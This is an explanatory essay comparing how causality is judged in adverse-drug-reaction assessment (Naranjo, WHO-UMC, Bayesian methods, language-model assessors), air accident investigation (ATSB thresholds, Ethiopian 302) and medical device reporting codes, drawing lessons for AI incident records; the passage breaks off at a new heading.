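Amoxicillin rashes are well documented (+1). This one appeared after she started the drug (+2) and improved when she stopped (+1), and the doctor's examination confirmed it (+1). She did not take the drug again or try a placebo, and nobody measured the drug in her blood or changed the dose, so questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 score zero. Question 9 also scores zero because she had no earlier exposure. That makes 5 points, with question 5 still to answer.

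Viral infections can also cause rashes. If the doctor thinks a virus could have caused this one by itself, the woman's total drops to 4 and the reaction is rated "possible". If the doctor doesn't know, the total stays at 5, which is "probable". If tests rule out a virus and the doctor can think of no other cause, the total rises to 7, which is also "probable". This one clinical judgement can change the total by three points, the most that any question on the scale can.

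Question 5 also works badly when causes combine. Suppose a man with kidney disease takes a painkiller that strains his kidneys, and they fail. If neither the disease nor the drug would have been enough alone, the correct answer is "no" and the case gains two points. An assessor who reads the question loosely will see "kidney disease" in the notes, answer "yes" and subtract one point. The scale also covers only one drug at a time and doesn't account for interactions between drugs, as Manjhi and colleagues note. For a patient on several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues recommend scoring each one and treating the one with the highest score as the most likely cause.

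### The WHO-UMC categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden works with the World Health Organization on international drug monitoring. In its system, the assessor chooses the category whose criteria best fit the case instead of assigning points. The criteria leave plenty of room for judgement. The table condenses the version that Manjhi and colleagues reproduce.

| Category | Criteria |
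|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease or other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised medical or pharmacological phenomenon; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable/likely | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are unlikely to explain the event; reasonable response to stopping the drug; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on stopping the drug may be missing or unclear |
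| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, though not impossible; disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional/unclassified | A proper assessment needs more data, or somebody is still examining additional data |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The report suggests a reaction, but the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

The amoxicillin rash would be "probable" if the doctor thinks a virus is an unlikely explanation and "possible" otherwise, so the assessment again depends on that judgement.

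Only the first four of the table's six categories are degrees of confidence. "Unlikely" means that the assessor has looked at the timing and the alternatives and concluded that the drug probably wasn't the cause. "Conditional" means that the assessor should be able to judge the case once more data arrives, such as a laboratory result due next week. "Unassessable" means that the case can't be judged because the missing information can't be recovered, perhaps because the clinic has lost the chart and nobody can trace the patient. Filing a conditional or unassessable case under "unlikely" treats missing evidence as evidence that the drug was harmless.

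However, the system does not fully separate missing information from confidence. "Possible" covers both a well-documented case with two equally good explanations and a case in which nobody recorded what happened after the patient stopped the drug. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell which kind of case it describes.

### The same rash by Bayes' rule

Bayesian assessment replaces categories with a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

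posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the drug caused the reaction divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The prior odds are the odds for patients like this one, before the assessor looks at the details of the case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a detail if the drug caused the reaction, divided by the probability of that detail if something else did.

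Suppose, with invented figures, that amoxicillin causes one in four of the rashes that appear in feverish patients taking it. The prior odds are then 1/3. Suppose also that a fifth-day onset is twice as probable for a drug rash as for a viral one, and that fading within three days of stopping the drug is three times as probable. The posterior odds are 1/3 × 2 × 3 = 2, or a probability of about 67%. Now suppose the woman later took amoxicillin again and the rash came back, and that this was ten times as probable for a drug rash. The odds would rise to 20 and the probability to 95%.

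This approach handles missing evidence better than the Naranjo scale. If nobody recorded whether the rash faded, and the gap is unrelated to the cause, the likelihood ratio for that detail is 1 and the odds don't change. The probability would then be 40%. With no details at all, the assessor uses the prior of 25% rather than the scale's "doubtful". Manjhi and colleagues add that the method can weigh several possible causes of one event at once.

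Its main difficulty is finding the numbers. With a prior of one in twenty instead of one in four, the same evidence on timing and fading gives a probability of only 24%. Good population data can supply a prior. Doll and Hill's comparison of smokers with nonsmokers, for example, would give prior odds of roughly 9 to 1 that smoking caused a given smoker's lung cancer. A new product may have no such data. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent can also count the same evidence twice.

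In practice, experts often supply the probabilities. Since 2018, Portugal's regional drug safety centre in Porto has used a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, in place of its panel of pharmacists and physicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*. Experts defined the network, so its output reflects their judgement as well as the facts of each case.

### How the 1981 paper tested the scale

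Raw agreement can make assessors look better than they are, because two people who answer "possible" nearly every time will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the share of cases on which the assessors agreed, and Pe is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each category. Suppose two assessors each call 90 of 100 cases "possible" and 10 "probable". They would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate" and up to 0.8 "substantial".

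Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists assess the same 63 suspected reactions three times. The cases were a random sample of those published in five leading medical journals in 1978. In the first round, the raters had only the conventional definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later, they scored the reshuffled cases with the ten questions. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. Four months after that, they scored the cases again, and each rater chose the same category as before in 80% to 97% of them.

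The improvement is large, but two features of the design probably favoured the scale. Every rater used the old definitions first and the questions second, so some of the gain may come from having seen the cases before. The cases also came from published reports, which are unusually complete. To check that the scale worked elsewhere, the team had three physicians score 28 new cases from a Toronto hospital, and their scores correlated well (0.76 to 0.87). The team did not compare these scores with unaided judgement.

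Naranjo and colleagues admit that raters can agree with each other and all be wrong. No test shows which reactions a drug caused, so they compared the raters with a consensus of three experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and found 79% to 84% agreement.

### Later studies found less agreement

In *Evaluation of the Reproducibility of the Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, Liang, Borgundvaag and colleagues (2014) took 24 published case reports that already included a Naranjo score. Four raters scored them again without seeing the original result. All four matched the published score in only five reports (21%). Individual raters matched the published category in 42% to 79% of reports, with weighted kappas, which penalise near misses less, from 0.12 to 0.61. These were the same kind of well-documented cases as in 1981, so record quality cannot fully explain the disagreement.

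Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, compared ten methods in a Brazilian public hospital. A pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students independently made 44 assessments from 24 reports. Agreement was low for both the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.36, uncertainty range 0.10 to 0.53) and the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.20, range 0.08 to 0.39). Varallo and colleagues prefer the WHO-UMC system, partly because it lets the assessor judge the quality of the report, but the two ranges overlap heavily. The results may also reflect the assessors' 12 hours of training as much as the methods.

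Experienced assessors did better in a study from Cape Town. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had four specialists assess 48 suspected reactions. For each case, a random pair used the WHO-UMC system and the other pair used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo scale. Kappa was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system and 0.27 for the Liverpool tool. The specialists were used to expert judgement and new to the Liverpool tool, which probably widened the gap. But *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, the developers' own paper, reported a kappa of only 0.43 among seven raters on 37 published cases.

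Mouton and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which assessors agreed with each other about equally well whether they used the Naranjo scale or expert judgement. The large gain in agreement reported in 1981 therefore hasn't held up well in other teams' studies.

Some studies of agreement compare scoring methods, while others compare the people using them. Varallo and colleagues describe an intensive-care study by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2012) that found strong agreement among three algorithms. One judge applied all three, so the study shows that one person tends to get similar answers from each method, but it doesn't show whether two people would agree. Intensive-care patients are also monitored constantly, so their charts are unusually full.

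### Why the results vary

Missing information is the most obvious reason. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital in Kansas City where trained pharmacists had filled in the scale. The answer was "unknown" for rechallenge in 88.2% of cases, for toxic concentrations in 93.7%, for changes in dose in 96.8% and for placebo in 98.8%. Information on dechallenge was rarely missing there, but *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* reports that it was unknown in 53.9% of 52 reactions in Ethiopia.

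In the Kansas City data, most of the scale's questions did little to distinguish one case from another. Pharmacists answered "yes" to each of the first three questions in at least 94% of cases, which gave almost every child four points. Questions 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 seldom added anything. In a typical case, the final category therefore depended on the questions about alternative causes and objective evidence, and the total could only fall between 3 and 7. As that range would suggest, 98% of the reactions were "possible" or "probable", and only 1.5% were "definite".

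Since "do not know" scores zero, the total also depends on how good the records are. Suppose the woman with the rash never went back to her doctor, so nobody examined the rash or knew whether it faded. With question 5 also unknown, her total would drop from 5 to 3 and her reaction from "probable" to "possible", even though the drug's part in the rash would be the same.

Assessors also differ in the ratings they favour. In Cape Town, one rater leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. Disagreement tends to be greatest on questions that need clinical judgement. In 1981 it was worst on question 5, where the pharmacists more often answered "do not know". In Cape Town, pharmacists and physicians also disagreed about how likely it was that an underlying disease explained the event.

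There is no gold standard for settling such disagreements. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the better evidence that high scores are informative. Among 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese inpatients, physician reviewers accepted 63% as real, but 94% of those with a Naranjo total of at least 5. However, the benchmark was still the opinion of two physicians, and such opinions can differ widely. In a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues, five senior experts judged 31 drug and event pairs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.05).

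### Language models as assessors

The US reporting system processed over two million reports in 2025, according to *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), which also cites the Arimone result. No panel of specialists can assess that many reports one by one, so several groups have tested whether language models could help.

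*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same Copenhagen department, compared small medical language models with a pharmacist and a physician on 150 US reports. The best combination of model and instructions matched the experts' final Naranjo category in 63.3% of reports, but matched their exact total in only 36 of the 150. With a second method, the same model matched the experts in just 23.3% of reports. The paper labels this method WHO-UMC but describes the steps of a separate WHO procedure for vaccines, so the result doesn't show how models handle the six categories above. When a report lacked the information, the models also tended to give confident answers, while the experts often answered "unknown".

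The two experts agreed with each other on every question in all 150 reports, and no reliability study described above found agreement close to that. The experts may have worked from firm shared conventions, in which case the 63.3% partly measures how well a model's answers happened to match those conventions.

The later Copenhagen study used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, which matched the experts' category in only 45.0% of cases. No single temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, helped overall. On 100 reports, the researchers raised the match rate to 72.0% by adjusting the temperature separately for each report, but they chose the settings by comparing the model's answers with the experts'. A new report would have no expert answer to compare with, so 72.0% is not an estimate of how the model would perform in use.

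Agreement on individual questions can also mislead. Across 723 reports, GPT-5.2 and the experts agreed perfectly on questions 7, 8 and 9, but only because the reports never contained the relevant information, so every answer scored zero. On question 2, the experts gave zero points in 99% of reports because treatment dates were missing, but the model often inferred that the drug came first and gave two points. The study counts this as an error, which is debatable, since people who report a reaction to a drug have usually taken it beforehand.

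Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, tested how well versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 could assign the six WHO-UMC categories to 337 drug and event pairs from 55 US cases. Agreement with the experts' majority verdict (kappa) ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the model and the instructions, while agreement among the experts was 0.76. One of the best configurations correctly classified 90% of the pairs that experts called "unlikely" but only 28% of those they called "possible". That is a serious limitation for disputed cases, many of which belong in the "possible" category.

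Among the studies that used the Naranjo scale, the system that best matched the experts' final categories had a person do the scoring. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, had four AI agents search the literature, check drug labels, classify symptoms and write up the clinical reasoning. A junior assessor then read their output and assigned the points. The categories matched the expert reference in 79.4% of 1,562 drug and event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. A junior assessor had also drafted the reference answers, which a senior expert then reviewed, so both sets of scores may reflect the same person's habits. The weak point was again alternative causes, covered by question 5, where agreement was 85.4% but kappa was only 0.27 because most answers were the same.

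These studies show that models can often reproduce a particular panel's judgement, which could be useful for sorting large numbers of reports. They don't show that the models identify causes correctly, because nobody knows the true cause in most of these cases. If the panel's members share a mistake, a model scores higher by repeating it than by avoiding it. Newer models may well match experts more closely, but that would not remove this problem.

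### The case for using a scale anyway

A scale forces assessors to give their reasons. Two doctors who label the same rash "possible" and "probable" by unaided judgement have little to discuss. If they answer the ten questions, they can see that they differ only over the virus, and that a test might settle it. Researchers traced the disagreements in 1981 and in Cape Town to particular questions. Mouton and colleagues quote an old criticism of expert judgement as "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". The later studies undermine the claim that algorithms are more reproducible, and nobody has established that they are more valid, but the point about accountability still seems right.

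Some evidence also suggests that assessors become more consistent when they agree on how to read the criteria. The three experts in the study by Ha and colleagues missed their own agreement target on a first set of trial cases. After discussing their differences, they reached a kappa of 0.64 on a second set and 0.76 in the main study. The cases differed each time, so the discussion may not explain all of the improvement, but it takes little effort and can be used with any scale.

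Some common complaints about scales are about how people use them. Murali and colleagues found almost no relation between a reaction's Naranjo score and its severity, and they count this against the scale's usefulness to doctors. But the score measures confidence that the drug caused the reaction, so it shouldn't track severity. The evidence that a drug caused a mild rash can be stronger than the evidence that it caused a death. Naranjo and colleagues recommended reporting the score instead of the category, because the boundaries between categories are artificial and a one-point difference can look like a real dispute. However, the score can seem more precise than it is, because its weights are arbitrary, as Varallo and colleagues point out. It makes more sense to publish the answers to the scale's ten questions, so that readers can see which facts were missing.

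High agreement is not always a good sign either. Mouton and colleagues mention the objection that efforts to maximise it suppress informative disagreement. If two competent assessors differ about a case, the evidence probably leaves room for doubt, and a forced consensus would hide that. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's software for handling reports lets a national drug safety centre that disagrees with the original reporter add its own assessment and leave the first one in place, according to the Monitoring Centre's *Documenting causality assessments*.

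## How air accident investigators name contributing factors

Air accident investigators start from the accident and look for everything that contributed to it, from a cracked part to the way an airline plans its crews' shifts, and they expect to find several factors. Drug safety assessors usually start from one suspected drug and ask whether it contributed to a reaction.

Annex 13, the ICAO document that defines an air accident, makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how this aim shapes the bureau's findings on air, sea and rail accidents. ICAO's manual, which the ATSB quotes, advises investigators to word causes with prevention in mind and to imply as little blame as practicable. They should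 still report a cause even if readers might infer blame from it. A finding might therefore state that the pilot did not lower the landing gear, without judging whether the pilot was careless. The manual recommends a definite statement when investigators are certain of a cause, and a word such as "probable" when they are only reasonably sure.

The no-blame rule also helps investigators get information, because people have less reason to hide their mistakes. Police and regulators can investigate the same accident, but they have to gather their own evidence.

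Older editions of Annex 13 defined only "causes", meaning the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Current editions also define "contributing factors", meaning actions, omissions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less probable or less severe.

### One probable cause or several factors

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists findings in its major reports and states a "probable cause" separately. Its investigators' manual defines probable cause as the conditions or events, or the collective sequence of them, that "most probably caused the accident to occur". The definition allows for several causes, although the term is singular.

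The ATSB quotes a 2000 study by RAND, a US research organisation, that describes two problems with the NTSB's practice of naming a probable cause. People involved in lawsuits treat the probable cause as a "roadmap to liability", whatever the investigation's purpose. The NTSB and the parties also demand more certainty before calling a cause "probable" when an accident attracts more attention, sometimes approaching proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could therefore be enough to include a factor in the probable cause of an obscure crash but not of a famous one.

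Canada's Transportation Safety Board uses three headings: findings as to causes and contributing factors, findings as to risk, and other findings. It does not distinguish causes from contributing factors. The risk heading lets investigators report a hazard without arguing that it played a part in the accident. For example, they can report that an airline trained its cabin crew badly for emergencies even if every passenger got out unhurt.

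Australia adopted a similar arrangement after trying others. Until 1983 the ATSB's predecessor named a single "cause" for each accident, and a tribunal criticised it for listing only a pilot's action in one case. It then listed "significant factors", without which the accident would not have occurred. Investigators generally took this to require near certainty, so they listed mostly technical failures and crew actions close to the accident. They rarely listed problems in organisations, which are harder to link to a particular accident. The ATSB now names "contributing factors" and normally avoids the word "cause", mainly because lawyers associate it with blame.

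### Existence, influence and importance

The ATSB puts each suspected factor through up to three tests. Suppose investigators suspect that a captain's fatigue contributed to an accident.

The test for existence is whether the captain was in fact fatigued. The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) tells investigators to look for direct observations, symptoms and possible sources of the factor. A colleague may have seen the captain napping, or the roster may show several early starts in a row. Investigators also ask what they would expect to find if the captain had been fatigued, and whether they have found it.

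To test for influence, investigators determine whether the fatigue contributed to the accident, to its severity or to another contributing factor. They mainly consider whether the same thing would have happened anyway, whether there is a plausible mechanism, how often fatigue has accompanied such events before, and whether something else explains the event better. Fatigue could plausibly explain why a captain forgot a checklist step, but not why an engine part broke. Investigators may also consider timing, location and strength.

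Investigators test a factor for importance only if it existed but failed the test for influence. For example, they may be unable to connect the captain's fatigue to the accident but find that the airline required excessive hours. Those hours would be worth reporting because they endanger later flights.

These questions resemble those on the Naranjo scale, and the ATSB drew partly on epidemiology and toxicology when it wrote them. The 2008 version includes a form of dechallenge. If a navigation instrument behaves erratically and recovers when somebody switches off a personal electronic device, the device may have been interfering with it. Investigators can use this test for an intermittent fault, but they can't rerun a crash without the suspected factor.

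ATSB investigators assess a proposed finding with an evidence table rather than by adding up points. The table lists each item of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. Investigators must include contrary evidence, and they treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is sufficient. The final report draws on these tables but does not include them, so outsiders cannot easily check how investigators weighed each item.

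The ATSB also limits the but-for test, which would otherwise include irrelevant factors. In one example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, the train leaves ten minutes late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time. But being late did not make the journey more dangerous, so the ATSB does not count it as a safety factor, its term for an event or condition that increases risk.

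In another example, a crew takes off in a crosswind above the airline's limit and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. Taking off in that wind was risky, and the crash would not have happened if the crew had waited. The ATSB still does not count the decision as a contributing factor, because the wind had no meaningful relationship to the crash. The same exclusion would be useful for AI incidents. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant and a lorry hits the user on the way there, the user would not have been hurt without the recommendation, but the recommendation did not make the journey unusually dangerous.

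### The 66 per cent threshold

Under the ATSB's definition, a safety factor is contributing if, without it, at least one of these would "probably" have been different:

- the accident would not have occurred
- its consequences would not have occurred or would have been less serious
- another contributing factor would not have occurred or existed

In the 2008 report, "probably" means more than 66 per cent likely. The ATSB's current list of definitions, *Investigation report terminology*, gives "66% or more". This threshold is higher than the balance of probabilities used in civil courts, which is usually taken as more than 50 per cent, and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

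The ATSB had briefly used 75 per cent or more, but changed the figure in early 2007 to match the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The ATSB considered the difference minimal in practice because such likelihoods are hard to estimate reliably. The number mainly gives investigators and readers a shared understanding of the word "probably".

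The last item in the definition has a large effect, because it lets investigators judge a chain of factors one link at a time. In the ATSB's example, a shift roster makes a ship's first mate tired, tiredness leads to a mistake, and the mistake leads to the ship running aground. Suppose each link is 67 per cent likely. If the links are independent and there is no other route from the roster to the grounding, the likelihoods multiply:

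roster to mistake: 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45

roster to grounding: 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30

The roster counts as a contributing factor even though the ship would probably have run aground without it. If each of the three links were 90 per cent likely, the whole chain would be about 73 per cent likely, so the problem is smaller when the evidence is strong.

The ATSB accepts this consequence because its aim is prevention. Fixing a bad roster protects every ship that uses it, far more than correcting one first mate would. A rule that required each factor to have probably changed the final outcome would exclude many of the organisational problems most worth fixing. But a researcher counting harms would overcount if they assumed that removing any single ATSB contributing factor would probably have prevented the harm. An AI incident record that traces a death back through a chatbot's behaviour to a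 decision made in training would need to state its confidence in the whole chain as well as in each link.

The ATSB also does not rank factors by how much they contributed, because ranking would require more judgements and some parties would read it as a ranking of blame. Instead, it ranks the organisational problems it finds by the risk they pose to future operations. AI incident records still need an estimate of how much the system contributed.

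The threshold drew criticism after one of its first uses, in the investigation of a fatal 2005 crash near Lockhart River, Queensland. Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), argued that 66 per cent was too low. The state coroner commended the ATSB for attempting a scientific approach but doubted that anyone could judge human behaviour so precisely. He also thought that more serious findings should require stronger evidence, as they do in Australian courts. The coroner and the head of a government review nevertheless found most of the criticism of the ATSB unwarranted, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

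The coroner's point about precision has some merit, though the ATSB's own guidance describes the boundaries as fuzzy. CASA was not a neutral critic, because the report had found limitations in its oversight of the airline, which the ATSB placed several causal links away from the cockpit. CASA's chief executive responded by denying that CASA had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the ATSB had not claimed. CASA later argued that such distinctions would never come through in a one-page press release or a few seconds on the radio. It was probably right, and the same problem probably applies to headlines in incident databases, which are even shorter.

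### Factors that nobody could show to have contributed

When a factor fails the test for influence but passes the test for importance, the ATSB lists it as an "other factor that increased risk" (an "other safety factor" in the 2008 report). After a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999, investigators reported that the runway had no grooves, although they did not think this had contributed. The information could still help protect later aircraft landing there in heavy rain.

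However, according to the ATSB's list of definitions, this category includes both factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which the evidence did not allow a reliable decision. The WHO-UMC system for drug reactions separates these cases into "unlikely" and "unassessable". The ATSB warns that a factor in this category may still have contributed, but a researcher who copies only the category into a spreadsheet will lose that warning.

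The ATSB's guidance for writing individual findings is better. Under it, investigators who lack evidence should state that the evidence was insufficient to reach a judgement, rather than use a low-probability word such as "unlikely".

Investigators of the Lockhart River accident had no cockpit voice recording of the flight. The ATSB acknowledged that many experts might think poor teamwork between the pilots had probably contributed, but it declined to make that finding because it does not accept the general likelihood of a factor as sufficient evidence about a particular accident. The report's chart of the accident used dashed lines for relationships that were possible but not probable, so readers could still see them. If chat logs are missing, an assessor could record suspected encouragement in the same way.

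### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed soon after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. An automated system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the investigation, with the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, taking part. The final report, published in December 2022, gave the "most probable cause" as repeated uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS and its "unrecoverable activation system", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The first contributing factor it listed was the MCAS design's reliance on a single sensor.

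The NTSB agreed that the MCAS inputs belonged in the probable cause, but wanted the crew's handling of trim and thrust included too. It also wanted the report to list the aircraft's collision with a foreign object, which it believed had damaged the sensor.

The BEA focused on the period between the damage to the sensor and the first MCAS activation. It objected that the report did not thoroughly analyse why the crew behaved as they did, including their training and experience. According to Flightradar24, the BEA believed that the crew's "inadequate actions" and poor teamwork contributed to the chain of events. It asked for five more crew-related contributing factors, including a failure to apply the procedure for an approaching stall, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

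Both agencies also suggested that the airline had not adequately trained its pilots in the measures Boeing recommended after the first MAX crash, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

Most of these claims are compatible. MCAS could have been dangerously designed, and a different response from the crew could still have saved the aircraft. The design and the crew's response would then both be but-for causes. The accounts conflict over whether the situation was "unrecoverable". If no crew could have recovered once MCAS activated, what the pilots did afterwards made no difference. But that would not answer the BEA's main point, which was about what they did before it activated.

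People also disagreed about how much each factor mattered. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says it had long been accepted that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the disaster, but that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played an even greater role in the accident sequence. Evidence that both factors contributed would not show which contributed more.

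Readers had reason to be wary of both main parties, because the Ethiopian state owns the airline and Boeing is an American company whose aircraft an American regulator had certified. The BEA's support for the NTSB carries some weight, since France is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and had little reason to protect Boeing. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said that lawyers suing over the crash "must be happy" with the report's focus on Boeing. He argued that ignoring other contributing factors meant missing important safety lessons.

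Under Annex 13, countries that take part in an investigation can comment on the draft report. If the lead investigators don't incorporate the comments, those countries can ask to have them appended to the final report, according to the NTSB, so that readers can compare the arguments in one place. An AI incident record could preserve disagreements in the same way, with a field for dissent.

In this case the procedure failed because the Ethiopian bureau did not include the NTSB's comments in its final report. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them on its own website. A month later, the NTSB (2023) published further comments objecting to several findings. It complained that the final report contained substantive changes made after its review, which its original comments could not have addressed. The NTSB could make its dissent public because it had the resources and standing to do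 so, which a family disputing a company's account of an AI incident may lack.

### Categories and rates that do not depend on the cause

Air safety specialists can classify and count an accident while still arguing about its cause. They use a standard list of occurrence categories, such as loss of control in flight, runway excursion and failure of an aircraft system. A team set up by ICAO and a joint US government-industry group maintains the list. The categories describe mainly what happened, and one accident can have several. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, analysts record both events and do not have to decide which was the "real" cause.

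When an accident can belong to more than one category, the category counts can add up to more than the number of accidents. Suppose a country has ten accidents in a year, of which six involved a system failure and seven involved a loss of control. The counts add up to 13 because at least three accidents involved both.

Accident rates don't depend on cause either. The usual measure is the number of accidents per million departures. Three accidents in 1.5 million departures give a rate of two per million, whether investigators blame the software, fault the training or never reach a conclusion. Flight 302 counts as one accident under both the Ethiopian and the American account. The rate measures how often flights end in accidents, but finding out how often automation contributed still requires a judgement about each case.

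Most events in Australia's aviation records never receive a full investigation. *New Challenges* (Blyth, 2021) reports that in 2007–08 the ATSB received about 15,200 notifications and recorded 8,299 aviation safety occurrences, but began only 77 investigations. Occurrences that were not investigated could still enter the statistics with a description of what happened.

### What makes these investigations hard to copy

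Air accident investigators can examine cases thoroughly partly because they choose only a few. The Lockhart River report took almost two years, and the flight 302 report took more than three and a half. Blyth describes growing demands for thoroughness, which required larger teams and longer investigations. Managers responded by giving low priority to accidents that seemed unlikely to yield general lessons, including some fatal ones, and the public disliked this. An AI incident database that receives hundreds of reports a year would also have to choose which cases to examine thoroughly, with far less money.

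Air accident investigators usually have better evidence than people classifying AI incidents. Airliners carry recorders designed to survive a crash, and investigators can examine the wreckage and maintenance records. People can still disagree about what physical evidence shows. After a Whyalla Airlines aircraft crashed in South Australia, the state coroner concluded that its two engines had failed independently. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau had concluded that the failures were connected, and it defended its analysis in a supplementary report.

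When the ATSB reviewed the methods of other safety investigation bodies, it found that their terms, models and processes had little in common. Many investigators seemed to rely on experience and intuition, and often did much of their analysis while writing the report. The ATSB designed its tests to improve on this, but they still depend on the judgement of the people who apply them.

The single "probable cause" is the part of air accident practice least worth copying. It encourages the parties to fight over one sentence, as they did over flight 302, and can make it easy to overlook factors outside that sentence. The ATSB cites an analysis of US airline accidents which found that only a small proportion of the factors in investigation reports concerned safety controls or organisational influences. The ATSB attributes such gaps to judging every factor by its direct relationship to the accident.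 If an AI incident record allowed only one cause, that cause would probably be a user's last action more often than a design decision made two years earlier.

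## How medical device reporting codes a suspected fault

Medical device reports use separate codes for the observed problem, the effect on the patient, and the company's investigation methods, findings and conclusions, rather than a single field for the cause. The company can update the codes as it learns more, so a report can include a suspected fault early without presenting it as confirmed. The main weakness is that the company investigating the device is usually the one that made it, whereas a public body leads an air accident investigation.

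### From first notice to final report

Suppose a hospital tells a manufacturer that its device may have injured a patient. In the US, the manufacturer normally has 30 days to report this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The deadline is five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

The initial report mostly repeats what the hospital said. The company then tries to get the device or its logs back, tests the device, checks production records and earlier complaints, and asks the hospital for details. It sends follow-up reports as it learns more, then a final report with its findings and conclusion. Nearly 30% of US reports over three and a half years were late or lacked the necessary dates, according to a BMJ study described by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

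The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains common codes for these reports. All of its members except China and Russia have fully adopted them, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy. In a guide for companies and hospitals, IMDRF (2026) explains how to choose codes from seven sets. The table gives the question each set answers and the code to use when nobody knows the answer yet.

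| Set | Question | Code if the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A | What problem did people observe with the device? | A26, Insufficient Device Problem Information |
| G | Which component was involved? | G07003, Insufficient Component Information |
| E | What signs, symptoms or conditions did the patient develop? | E2401, Insufficient Information |
| F | What were the consequences for the patient? | F24, Insufficient Health Impact Information |
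| B | How did the company investigate, or how will it? | B21, Type of Investigation Not Yet Determined |
| C | What did the investigation find? | C21, Results Pending Completion of Investigation |
| D | What did the company conclude was the root cause? | D16, Conclusion Not Yet Available |

IMDRF expects every report to include at least one code from each set. A company that knows only the name of the device can still file a complete report, and readers can tell that it lacked the information rather than skipped the field. The company may not use the interim codes B21, C21 or D16 in a final report, so it must eventually give a result or state that it found none.

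The A codes describe what people observed at the time, even if the investigation later contradicts those observations. In one of the guide's examples, a hospital reports that a patient monitor sounded no alarm. The manufacturer checks the logs, tests the monitor and finds that it works. The final report keeps the code for "No Audible Alarm" (A160102) and adds the manufacturer's finding, "Device Problem Excluded" (C1902).

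The codes for health effects separate harm from cause less clearly. IMDRF advises companies to code a harm only if they can confirm its connection to the device. The one exception is F29, for a death unrelated to the reported event. A company can therefore code a death as an effect of the event (F02) or as unrelated to it (F29), but the guide has no code for a death whose connection to the device is still in dispute. AI incident records would need such a code so that people can report a death without implying its cause.

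### A missed pneumonia, stage by stage

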